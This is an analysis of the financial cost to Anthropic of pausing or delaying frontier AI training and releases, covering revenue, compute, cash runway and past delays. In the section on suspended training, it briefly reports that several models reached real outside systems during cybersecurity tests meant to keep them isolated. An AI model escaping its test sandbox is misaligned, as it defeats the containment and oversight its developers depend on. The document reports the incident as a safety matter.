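In the third quarter of 2026, many users thought that competitors had caught up with Claude or passed it. Revenue growth fell to 47%, from 144% in the second quarter, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*. The quarterly increase in dollars also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

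Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's models, writing that users disliked Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He also mentions concerns about how Anthropic retained data from users of Fable, another of its models, and claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Damodaran agrees that OpenAI gained market share but adds two causes that have little to do with Claude's quality: Anthropic lacked computing capacity, and some businesses moved to cheaper open models.

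OpenAI did not release Astra until September, so it could have affected only the last weeks of the quarter. Anthropic's September price cut must also have reduced what it earned from each task.

The shortage of capacity matters even more. If revenue had grown by 144% again, it would have reached about $28 billion, but Anthropic booked $17 billion. Weaker models don't account for the whole gap, because the company was already paying high prices for short-term chips and could not have served that much extra demand. Growth would have slowed somewhat even with the best model in the world.

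Anthropic had also had a slow quarter before. Its revenue grew by only 48% in the last quarter of 2025, then by 132% in the next, so one slow quarter doesn't prove that growth has permanently weakened. Mowshowitz expected growth to recover in the fourth quarter because he considered Opus 5.5, released in September, clearly the best model available. He also quotes a less confident forecaster, who had bet that Anthropic's run rate would not grow tenfold in 2026, to about $90 billion. The forecaster had given up the bet as lost but now saw a 30% chance of winning it.

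Anthropic's revenue rose by almost half that quarter, even though many users thought it had fallen behind. But conditions were milder than they would be in a pause, because Anthropic kept releasing models and customers could expect another soon. A company that had announced it would release nothing for six months might do worse, since customers would know that no new model was coming soon.

Investors reacted more sharply than customers. By 26 October, some had lowered their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion, while its revenue was growing by 47% a quarter. Khaleej Times dates the fall to the week after Anthropic disclosed financial details at an investor event, while Yeni Şafak measures it from mid-August.

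Claude's reputation accounted for only part of the $500 billion loss. Investors were also selling AI and technology shares around the world, partly because of rising interest rates. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's value in prediction markets fell by only about 4% after the news of its third-quarter revenue, since traders already knew that its models had gone through a bad period. By 30 November, with Opus 5.5 on sale, the share price implied a value of about $1.8 trillion. Much of the loss had been temporary, but the recovery would have come too late for a company trying to raise money in late October.

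### The growth that the share price assumes

The offer price valued Anthropic at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and by 30 November the multiple had risen to about 26.

Banks and brokers that follow the shares expect revenue to at least double by 2027. Needham forecasts growth of more than 150% in fiscal 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *How High Can ANT Stock Go?*. If revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 only matched the third quarter's, that growth would bring 2027 revenue to at least $125 billion. William Blair calculated that the offer price valued the company at nine times its estimate of 2027 sales, which implies sales of $122 billion to $167 billion, depending on which shares it counted. Melius Research expects annual earnings to eventually exceed $5 a share, with an operating margin above 30%. With about 18 billion shares, $5 a share is $90 billion of profit,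 which at a 30% margin would require $300 billion of revenue, and more after accounting for tax.

Cape Fear Advisors calculated the return for a buyer of Anthropic shares at a $2 trillion valuation, assuming that after next year the company would grow as fast as Alphabet did in its best decade. If next year's revenue were $193 billion, the buyer would make 11.4% to 13.9% a year over ten years. If the third-quarter slowdown continued and revenue reached only $82 billion, the return would be 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% that US government bonds pay. Buying at $1.8 trillion would add about one percentage point to each figure, provided the company ended up worth the same. Under these assumptions, whether the shares beat a safe bond depends on growth in a single year, and a long pause in 2027 would fall in that year.

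Damodaran argued that investors would price Anthropic by fashionable measures such as run-rate revenue, without trying to estimate its value, so a week later he attempted his own estimate in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026). Mint reports three scenarios for 2036. The growth rates below start from the third-quarter run rate of $68 billion.

| Scenario | Revenue in 2036 | Average growth per year | Operating margin | Value of the shares |
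|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | $1.5 trillion | 36% | 40% | $4.04 trillion |
| Base | $1 trillion | 31% | 27.5% | $1.475 trillion |
| Worst | $200 billion | 11% | Close to mass-market levels | Minus $373 billion |

In the worst case, Anthropic triples its revenue and still fails because it has promised to pay for far more computing capacity than it can use profitably. Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share* reports that Damodaran later put the debt in Anthropic's compute leases at nearly $500 billion and lowered his estimate of the company's value to about $1.35 trillion, or $77 a share. Anthropic would have to keep doubling its revenue in the next few years, before growth slowed, to reach $1 trillion of revenue.

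In his valuation, Anthropic's profit margin depends on how much of its revenue comes from the best models. He expects sellers of those models to keep close to 40% of their revenue as operating profit and sellers of cheap, mass-market models about 10%, according to Financial Express. He assumes that Anthropic will earn three-quarters of its revenue from the best models, which gives an average margin of 32.5% before he deducts the cost of regulation. If Anthropic went a long time without one of the best models and that share fell to one-quarter, the margin would drop to 17.5%, and the company would lose almost half its operating profit even if its revenue stayed the same.

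A delay of a few weeks need not have this effect, since Anthropic could return to the top with its next release. Some investors doubt that any AI company can stay there, with or without a delay. In *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026), Will Hobbs of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald said the valuation was too high given how little anyone knew about the size of the market or the companies' protection from competitors.

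### What the prospectus warns about safety measures

Anthropic told investors that releasing more capable models is essential to attracting customers and increasing revenue, and that stronger safeguards can delay those models, The Indian Express reports. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic warned that such safeguards might make its models improve more slowly "relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also said slower growth could leave it short of cash and increase the risk of default.

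Companies list risks broadly in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. Anthropic also warned of the opposite risk, that managing safety badly could damage its brand and business. Customers who trust Claude with their software and confidential information might forgive a late model more easily than a dangerous one.

Cathie Wood, who runs the fund manager ARK, thinks Anthropic benefits from keeping its most advanced work in-house because rivals have fewer chances to learn from it, Asianet Newsable reports. She also estimates that the cost of training AI is falling by about 75% a year, which she thinks allows Anthropic to train better models. Keeping a model in-house could offset some of the cost of not releasing it, but it would not cover the cost of delaying a training run.

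The word "relative" matters in Anthropic's warning because customers compare Claude with whatever else they can buy that month. If OpenAI and Google slowed down for as long as Anthropic did, its customers would have few better closed models to switch to, although the makers of open models could still catch up. If Anthropic slowed down alone, its competitors would have another chance every month to take its highest-paying customers.

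## What a pause would cost

A short pause would cost Anthropic mainly the sales it missed while customers waited or went elsewhere. A long one would also leave it paying for computing capacity it had no use for. One formula covers both:

cost of a pause = profit forgone + payments for capacity that Anthropic cannot reuse − spending avoided

The results below are calculations from published figures, not forecasts by Anthropic. They are rough because they also depend on assumptions about growth and customers' behaviour.

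### From lost sales to lost profit

Suppose a pause costs Anthropic $100 of sales. It would have spent about $15 of that on the chips that answered customers' requests and about $19 on marketing and fees to cloud partners. If it can use the chips for something else or stop renting them, it loses the remaining $66, which would have been profit. If it must keep paying for the chips while they sit idle, it loses $81. If it must do so but can stop renting $10 worth of other chips, it loses $71.

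These proportions come from Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026. In them, Tom's Hardware found that 85% of revenue remained after the cost of serving customers, and 66% after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. The calculations below use 66% as the standard margin and 81% when the serving chips stand idle. Both margins apply only if marketing spending falls along with sales; otherwise, the losses would be larger.

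Before the accounts were public, the PitchBook analyst Rolfes gave a much lower margin of 44% in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. He probably could not see how Anthropic divided its compute bill between customers and research. The margin may also fall. Mint's *Anthropic has more cash than Nvidia and Apple combined* explains that Anthropic records compute as an expense only when the capacity becomes available. Much of the cost of its recent contracts has therefore yet to appear in its results.

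Anthropic would pay for its training chips with or without a pause, but it would lose the work they would have done during one. It could rent extra chips later to catch up, or accept that its next model will arrive late and earn less. An estimate that included both the full rental cost and the full lost revenue would count the same loss twice.

### How Anthropic divides its compute

Most of Anthropic's compute does not serve customers. The table shows Tom's Hardware's partly estimated breakdown of the first-half bills.

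| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 66% |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 100% |

Spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold in a year, while the cost of serving customers only slightly more than doubled. The first category makes up 66% of the total, but training alone accounts for less, because the category also includes experiments and Anthropic staff's own use of Claude. Much of this internal use is inference, although no customer pays for it.

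Anthropic can switch at least some computing capacity between training models and serving customers. According to *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, UA.News' summary of a Fortune report, Anthropic wrote its own software to distribute work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. A chip that can train a model can usually run one too. But a large training run needs thousands of closely connected chips in one place, and some of that expensive networking would be of little use when the chips answered separate customers' requests. Anthropic has not published what share of its training capacity it could switch to customers within a few weeks.

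### One month's delay to a training run

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. If that spending was split as it was in the first half, training, research and internal use cost about $2.2 billion a month. If the delayed run would have used a fifth of that, the delay would free about $430 million worth of compute a month.

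Anthropic could use the freed chips in place of some of its short-term compute. It took on $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter and told investors that it expected its use "to continue to increase in the near term". The switch would save $430 million if short-term capacity cost the same as the freed chips, and about $650 million if it cost 50% more. Both figures assume that the rental agreements would let Anthropic stop in time.

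Anthropic could also use the freed chips to sell more of Claude. In the first half, each dollar spent on serving customers brought in nearly $7 of revenue. The third-quarter figure may have been much lower, because short-term chips were expensive. But even if all $5 billion of those short-term chips served paying customers, Anthropic earned about $2.70 of revenue for each dollar of serving compute. At that rate, the freed chips would bring in almost $1.2 billion of sales, or about $900 million after partner fees and marketing. Anthropic would earn that much only if all the freed chips suited the work and enough customers were waiting to buy at current prices.

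A pause would reduce revenue months later by delaying a new model. If revenue would otherwise grow by 20% a quarter and the delay sets it back one month, sales in each month would be about 6% lower than without the pause. If Anthropic caught up after one quarter, it would lose $1.2 billion of revenue, or about $800 million of profit at the 66% margin. To catch up, it would also need another month of chip time for the training run.

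| Effect of a one-month delay | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Profit forgone while sales run a month behind for one quarter | $0.8 billion |
| Extra chip time to catch up | $0.4 billion |
| Savings or earnings from the freed chips | −$0.4 billion to −$0.9 billion |
| Net cost | $0.3 billion to $0.8 billion |

If Anthropic could not reuse any of the chips, the delay would cost about $1.2 billion. If it stayed a month behind for a whole year, it would lose about $6.4 billion of revenue and $4.3 billion of profit. Even that is less than 2% of its cash after the listing.

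The savings come immediately, so Anthropic's quarterly results could look better during the delay than before it. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur, calculated for Observer that spending about 7% less on compute would have eliminated the company's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026.

### Six months without a new model

Anthropic could go six months without a new model if it delayed training or withheld a release. The table starts from revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and adds up revenue over the next two quarters.

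| Revenue during the pause | Growth without a pause | Revenue forgone | Profit forgone at 66% | Cost if serving chips stand idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20% a quarter | $10.9 billion | $7.2 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Falls 10% a quarter | 20% a quarter | $15.8 billion | $10.4 billion | $12.8 billion |
| Flat | 47% a quarter | $27.7 billion | $18.3 billion | $22.4 billion |
| Falls 10% a quarter | 47% a quarter | $32.6 billion | $21.5 billion | $26.4 billion |

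The rows with 20% growth are more useful. If revenue kept growing at the third quarter's rate of 47%, it would total about $200 billion over the next four quarters, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*. Digitec thinks growth will probably slow further, partly because Anthropic would run short of chips to serve so many customers. Sales that Anthropic had no capacity to make don't count as a cost of pausing.

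In a plausible middle case, revenue stays flat during the pause itself because customers who had been waiting for capacity replace those who leave. A fall of 10% a quarter would mean that customers were clearly leaving faster than new ones arrived. Anthropic's quarterly revenue would then be $13.7 billion after six months, still more than in the second quarter of 2026.

Delaying training would cost somewhat less than withholding a release because it would free chips. At the rate assumed for the one-month delay, those chips would be worth about $2.6 billion over six months.

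If sales stayed flat, a six-month pause would use up about $10 billion of the roughly $237 billion in cash that Anthropic had after the listing. Sales would bring in $33.9 billion, or $27.5 billion after partner fees and marketing. Payments to suppliers would take $34.9 billion, half of the amount scheduled for the first year. Staff and everything else would cost roughly $2.7 billion, based on what is left of third-quarter revenue after subtracting compute, partner fees, marketing and the $2.5 billion of adjusted operating income that the Tribune reports. If sales fell by 10% a quarter, the pause would use up about $14 billion. Both totals leave out any short-term capacity that Anthropic went on to rent.

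The larger cost could come after the pause. If revenue stayed flat for six months and then grew by 20% a quarter again, Anthropic would be growing from a lower base, and its revenue in the following year would be about $109 billion instead of $157 billion. That $48 billion gap is more than four times the revenue lost during the pause. The gap would close if the next model were so good that customers quickly returned and spent as much as they would have without a pause. There is little evidence in Anthropic's history about whether they would, because the company has never gone six months without a release since its sales became large.

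If Anthropic took a model that brings in 30% of its revenue offline for three months, and half of customers' spending on it moved to other Claude models, Anthropic would lose about $2.5 billion of sales and, with the chips idle, about $2.1 billion of profit. If all of the spending went to competitors, both losses would double.

### A full halt

The first year of a full halt would cost Anthropic about $55 billion compared with a year of flat sales. That is $67.8 billion of lost revenue minus the partner fees and marketing Anthropic would no longer have to pay for. Compared with sales growing 20% a quarter, the halt would cost about $88 billion. Leaving the SpaceXAI contract by the end of June 2027 would reduce either figure by about $9 billion.

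How long Anthropic could survive a pause depends on its cash. The calculations below start from about $237 billion, which is its September balance plus the proceeds of the two share sales. They exclude whatever it has spent or earned since.

After paying suppliers the $69.8 billion due in the first year, Anthropic would have about $167 billion left. Payments would then average about $116 billion a year, so the money would last a little over 17 more months, for a total of about 2.4 years.

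That average assumes that the $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030 includes the first year's $69.8 billion. It almost certainly does, since IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic divided its total commitments into only two groups, those due by 31 December 2030 and those due from 2031 to 2045. If the first year's $69.8 billion were additional, the money would last about 2.2 years instead.

Some contracts would let Anthropic hold out longer, and staff costs would shorten the time slightly. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above. The table counts time from 1 October 2026, when the payment schedule starts, but Anthropic could hold out almost exactly as long if the halt began in December.

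| Assumption | How long the cash lasts |
|---|---|
| Anthropic pays only its suppliers, on schedule | 2.4 years |
| It also pays $5.4 billion a year for staff and other costs | 2.3 years |
| It stops paying SpaceXAI at the end of June 2027 | 2.7 years |
| It postpones $42 billion of Broadcom rent with convertible notes | 3.1 years |

The staff figure is about $1 million a year for each of the roughly 5,300 employees. It includes offices, lawyers and all other costs except compute and marketing.

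The timing of deliveries matters more. Anthropic's capacity arrives gradually, so the average of $116 billion probably overstates the payments due in late 2027 and understates those due in 2030. If annual payments climbed steadily from a rate of $75 billion in October 2027, the cash would cover them for about 2.7 years rather than 2.4. Late construction would also delay payments to suppliers that bill only on delivery, such as Nscale. But the schedule leaves out contracts without a fixed price, and if the chips ordered under those arrived on time from 2027 onwards, Anthropic would run out of money sooner.

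A halt might prevent partners from delivering some of the computing capacity Anthropic has contracted for. The Standard reports that Anthropic warned that this capacity is at risk if partners cannot raise the money to buy chips. Lenders would be reluctant to finance chips for a company that had stopped selling anything. If a partner failed to deliver for that reason, Anthropic would probably owe less, but it would also have less capacity when it wanted to restart.

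Anthropic had about $14.8 billion of bank credit on top of its cash at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. It could not safely count on this credit during a pause, because banks might refuse to lend and breaking a loan condition could make some bills due sooner. Anthropic would also need cash to restart. If it kept $50 billion for that, it could pay suppliers and staff for about 1.9 years before it had to raise money, leave contracts or resume sales.

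### Who bears the loss

Shareholders would notice a pause first. Each 10% fall from the $83 offer price would be a paper loss of $8.30 per share, or $150 billion of the $1.5 trillion fully diluted valuation. The holdings below are approximate and cover the main groups.

| Shareholders | Shares | Paper loss from a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, if it converts all its notes | 3.48 billion | $29 billion |
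| Google | 1.8 billion | $15 billion |
| The seven co-founders | 1.7 billion | $14 billion |
| Buyers in the public offering | 0.98 billion | $8 billion |
| Employees, investment funds and everyone else | About 10 billion | $84 billion |

These losses overlap with the forgone profit, so adding the two together would double-count. A share price reflects the profits investors expect, so a lower price partly reflects the profit lost during the pause. But the fall in price can be much larger than that lost profit, because investors also change their expectations for later years.

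If a pause delayed all of Anthropic's future profits by six months but left them otherwise unchanged, an investor who wants a return of 10% a year would pay about 4.7% less for the company, a paper loss of $70 billion. That is far more than the $7 billion to $13 billion of profit forgone if growth would otherwise have been 20% a quarter. The price would fall further if investors concluded that Anthropic had permanently lost customers to OpenAI. The price might hardly move if they had expected the pause or thought it had prevented a disaster.

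Many suppliers would lose little in a short pause because they have take-or-pay contracts. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) quotes Veni Dhir of the investment firm ADP Ventures: "The biggest guaranteed winners are the infrastructure layer." This guarantee depends on Anthropic's ability to pay. If a full halt used up all $237 billion, about $660 billion of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic had promised suppliers would remain unpaid. They could avoid part of this loss by not building capacity that was still only planned, or by renting finished capacity to someone else.

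Investors who own no Anthropic shares could also lose money. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI investment accounts for half of the S&P 500's growth in earnings per share. A six-week training delay would not disrupt that investment, but a full halt might, and shares in chip makers and cloud companies are priced on the assumption that AI companies will keep buying.

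If Anthropic withdrew a model or halted completely, its customers would have to test another model, rewrite some of their software and perhaps accept worse results. Many companies would face the cost of switching, which does not appear in Anthropic's accounts or in any published figure. According to Observer, Menlo Ventures, which owns Anthropic shares, surveyed nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies and estimated that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on language models through direct software connections.

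### Stopping alone or together

Menlo estimates that OpenAI receives another 31% of that spending. If Anthropic went six months without a new model while OpenAI kept releasing them, OpenAI would be an obvious alternative for Anthropic's customers. If both companies paused, the developers that share the remaining 14% would have to win over customers who had mostly chosen not to use them.

The financial difference depends on how many customers would leave. The next table assumes that revenue falls by 10% a quarter if Anthropic stops alone. If all leading developers stop, it assumes that revenue either stays flat or grows by 10% a quarter as Anthropic uses new capacity to serve waiting customers. The baseline is 20% growth, and the last column assumes that growth returns to that rate after the pause.

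| Six months without a new model | Revenue forgone | Profit forgone at 66% | Revenue forgone in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone, revenue falls 10% a quarter | $15.8 billion | $10.4 billion | $69 billion |
| All leading developers, revenue flat | $10.9 billion | $7.2 billion | $48 billion |
| All leading developers, revenue grows 10% a quarter | $5.6 billion | $3.7 billion | $25 billion |

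Pausing alongside rivals rather than alone would therefore save Anthropic roughly $3 billion to $7 billion of profit during the pause. The saving in the following year could be several times larger, because Anthropic would keep more of its customers. A joint delay in training might also lower the price of short-term compute, since rivals would have spare chips too. At the third quarter's level of use, each 10% drop in that price would save Anthropic $500 million a quarter.

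A full halt by Anthropic alone would have one financial advantage over a joint halt, because its idle chips would be easier to rent out. For every 10% of its supplier payments that it recovered, Anthropic would save about $7 billion in the first year and nearly $12 billion a year after that. But after two years of stopping alone, it would probably have to rebuild its business from almost nothing, whereas after a joint halt no leading competitor would have taken its customers.

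Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow the frontier of AI on its own, apart from admitting outside evaluators. In *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, itbb goes further and argues that Anthropic could not pause alone while rivals raced ahead and investors who had just supplied $30 billion expected growth. The figures support this argument for a long halt but not for a short delay. Being a month behind OpenAI would cost Anthropic at most a few billion dollars, and it now has almost eight times that $30 billion in cash.

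### The assumptions that change the results most

Six months of flat revenue would cost about two and a half times as much if we assume growth of 47% a quarter instead of 20%. The profit margin on the lost growth affects the cost almost as much. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute bill by about $4.3 billion, so each extra dollar of sales coincided with about 80 cents of extra compute. If Anthropic needed all of that compute to make the extra sales, it earned almost nothing on them after partner fees and marketing, and giving up similar growth would cost it very little profit. But a good part of the compute probably went to training and research, which would put the margin somewhere between zero and 66%.

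It is harder to judge how fast Anthropic could grow after a pause. Before the listing, PitchBook (2026) calculated that a valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. To reach that from the third quarter of 2026, revenue would have to grow by 11% to 13% a quarter. If revenue first stayed flat for six months, it would then have to grow by 13% to 15% a quarter. That is a modest increase for a company whose slowest quarterly growth since the end of 2024 was 47%, although the current valuation is well above $965 billion and requires more revenue.

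The date of the pause may matter most, because the supplier bills rise steeply. From late 2027, Anthropic would need revenue of about $150 billion a year to cover suppliers, staff, marketing and partner fees. If its revenue had reached only $100 billion by then, six months without growth would use up about $20 billion of its cash, twice as much as the same pause in early 2027. If Anthropic began a full halt in October 2027 with $237 billion in the bank, it would run out of money in just under two years.

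## What Anthropic has delayed, withheld or refused, and what it cost

Anthropic has never tried anything close to a full halt. The pauses it has accepted lasted from about a week to four months, and it kept selling Claude during all of them. The table lists the main pauses and an interruption that the US government imposed.

| What stopped | Kind | Length | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Withheld release | Almost a week, February 2025 | Amodei |
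| General release of Mythos-class models | Withheld release | About four months, February to June 2026 | Anthropic |
| Access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Withdrawn model | 18 days, June 2026 | US government |
| Some training tasks and outside cybersecurity tests | Delayed training, in part | Several weeks, summer 2026 | Anthropic |
| Pre-training of the next base model | Delayed training | At least six weeks, November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic |
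| General release of new frontier models | Withheld release | Announced 30 November 2026, no end date | Anthropic |

Anthropic chose not to release the first Claude in 2022 and later offered it only to users it had approved, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. The company had few sales to lose then, since it booked only $41 million in all of 2023.

### Releases held back

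In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help someone make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says that competitors were hurrying to release their own models and that Amodei was closing a multibillion-dollar funding round. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

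Amodei called the decision painful, but it cost Anthropic little. The company booked $376 million in revenue that quarter, or about $29 million a week. Even if the new model had doubled sales from its first day, a week's delay would have cost only about $29 million in sales. The funding round closed in early March at a valuation of $61.5 billion, and revenue doubled in the following quarter.

Anthropic restricted the Mythos models for much longer. They were the most capable it had built and were unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic had the first of them in February 2026 but offered none to the general public until June. In the meantime, it let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their own systems. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (Askayo, 2026) reports that in early June Anthropic extended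 this programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers.

In October, Amodei replied publicly to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had criticised the company. He wrote that releasing the model to everyone would have been "much more economically rational" and that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead, but he did not put a figure on the cost. Mowshowitz reprinted the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

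Anthropic's reported run rates imply sales of about $8 billion from March to May. If a general release of Mythos would have added 10% to that, Anthropic gave up about $800 million of sales and, at the 66% margin used earlier, about $500 million of profit. If it would have added 30%, the lost profit was about $1.6 billion. These estimates are rough, and the true figure may be lower because customers already wanted more of Claude than Anthropic could supply, so it might not have had the chips to serve a popular new model too.

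The restriction also had commercial benefits. Shakarian told Fortune (2026) in April that working closely with industry partners "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world", who help decide which AI models large companies buy. Richard Whaling of the cybersecurity company Charlemagne Labs shared Anthropic's worry about misuse but suspected it had other motives too. Neither point shows that the danger was invented, but a company that can charge selected customers for a restricted model, and improve its reputation with them, gives up less than one that keeps the model entirely to itself.

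Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter, even though for more than two months most customers could not buy its best model. Its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. Its lead may explain part of this. If Anthropic was several months ahead, its older models were still competitive and customers had no better alternative. A company level with its competitors could lose much more by withholding a release.

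Anthropic probably had a smaller lead when it announced its current hold on new releases. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, Amodei said some advanced models had not met the company's standards for general release. Anthropic also limited its own use of one model while it continued testing. It will resume general releases when its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse, have improved. Eadicicco reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays", again without giving a figure.

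Customers may not notice this hold for some time. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, at intervals of 84 and 69 days. At that pace, customers would not expect another version until the second half of January 2027. If the hold ended by then, it might cost Anthropic very little. If it lasted until the summer, Anthropic would be selling a seven-month-old model when free open models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

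### The model the government switched off

Anthropic released Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model for the general public, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to AllMind, the company publicly disputed the basis for the order.

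The government therefore caused the suspension, although Anthropic applied it more widely than the wording required. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality, including foreign employees of its American customers. When the controls ended, Fable 5 returned to general sale, but Mythos 5 returned only for a group of American organisations.

These 18 days are the only known case in which customers suddenly lost Anthropic's newest models. At the $47 billion run rate Anthropic had reported in May, its revenue over 18 days would have been about $2.3 billion. If a tenth of customers' spending had already moved to Fable 5 and none of it went back to older Claude models, Anthropic would have lost about $230 million.

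Anthropic's total revenue for the quarter shows no sign of a larger loss. It was 6% above the forecast the company made before the order, around the time of its confidential filing on 1 June.

Withdrawing an established model could cost Anthropic more than withdrawing Fable 5 did. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, so few could have built important software around it, and they could return to the Claude model they had used the week before. They could also blame the government. A customer who has depended on a model for six months would have more work to do to replace it, and might be less forgiving if Anthropic had chosen to remove it.

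### Training suspended or postponed

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic discovered that several of its models had reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that should have kept them isolated. It suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). These environments are settings, such as a simulated computer system, where AI companies improve a model after pre-training by giving it tasks and scoring its results. The pause lasted several weeks, according to Anthropic's own *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August.

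The pause affected only part of Anthropic's training, and the company gave no estimate of the cost. Some of the chips were probably available for other work. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the day after announcing the pause and Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Revenue growth slowed that quarter, but the shortage of computing capacity explains that better than a few weeks of restricted training does. Any damage to Claude's quality from the pause would probably have appeared in later models.

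In its October prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new base model, the pre-trained model from which a company develops the versions it sells, for more than a month. This is the largest training delay that Anthropic has announced. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic delayed the run to protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A thief who copied them could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards.

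Hindustan Times describes this as a pause in training already under way, but the wording of the prospectus also fits a run that had not yet started, and the essay of 30 November gives November as the original starting date. The October and November announcements probably refer to the same delay, because the length and the main reason match. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical article by a software developer, also treats them as the same. By the end of November, Amodei had added a second reason for the delay, to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as people intend).

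Anthropic is using the time partly to move staff to safety and security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had already transferred dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run models. More than 100 others are now following, including some senior technical leaders. At roughly $1 million a year per employee, the figure used earlier, 100 people cost Anthropic about $12 million over six weeks. It would pay them anyway, but it loses the work they would otherwise have done on new models.

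If the estimate for a one-month delay holds for a slightly longer one, six weeks would cost Anthropic about $0.5 billion to $1.2 billion. Smaller research projects are continuing, which can reduce the loss. The Russian magazine Profile reports that Amodei expected them to make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

The delay may matter more for Anthropic's competitive position. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would erase half of a three-month lead. Some competitors are also moving quickly. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

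Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares had fallen to $73.85 on 25 November, below the offer price, but had recovered to $91.88 before Amodei's announcement. On the day of the announcement they rose 15.9% to close at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. The rise added about $190 billion to the value of its outstanding shares.

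This gain should not be credited to the delay. Tech Trenches notes that the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. The recovery had also begun several days earlier, and attentive investors had known about a training delay since October. The price movement shows only that any fear about the delay did not outweigh the reasons for buying.

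### Customers and uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic has also turned away revenue without pausing anything. In 2025, it stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, including those that operate through other countries. Amodei wrote in his October reply that Anthropic had given up significant short-term business to avoid helping China's military and intelligence services. He believed no other leading AI company had imposed the same limit.

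He did not say how much business this was. Anthropic's revenue was $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so if Chinese-controlled companies had provided a tenth of that, losing them would have cost about $140 million a quarter. Growth from other customers would have covered that loss several times over, since revenue rose by about $660 million in the next quarter. The company's valuation also rose, from $183 billion in September to $350 billion in November.

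The dispute with the Pentagon was more dangerous for Anthropic. In February 2026, the company refused to let the US military use Claude for every lawful purpose, because it objected to mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, declared the company a supply chain risk.

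A customer that disagreed with Anthropic would normally just buy from someone else, but this one could also discourage others from dealing with the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and said that customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand additional protection in their contracts. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic's public stance could have seriously damaged its future.

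Anthropic obtained a preliminary court order against the government on 26 March. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. But in September, a divided appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another law, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. AllMind listed the federal revenue at risk among the figures investors still needed from the prospectus.

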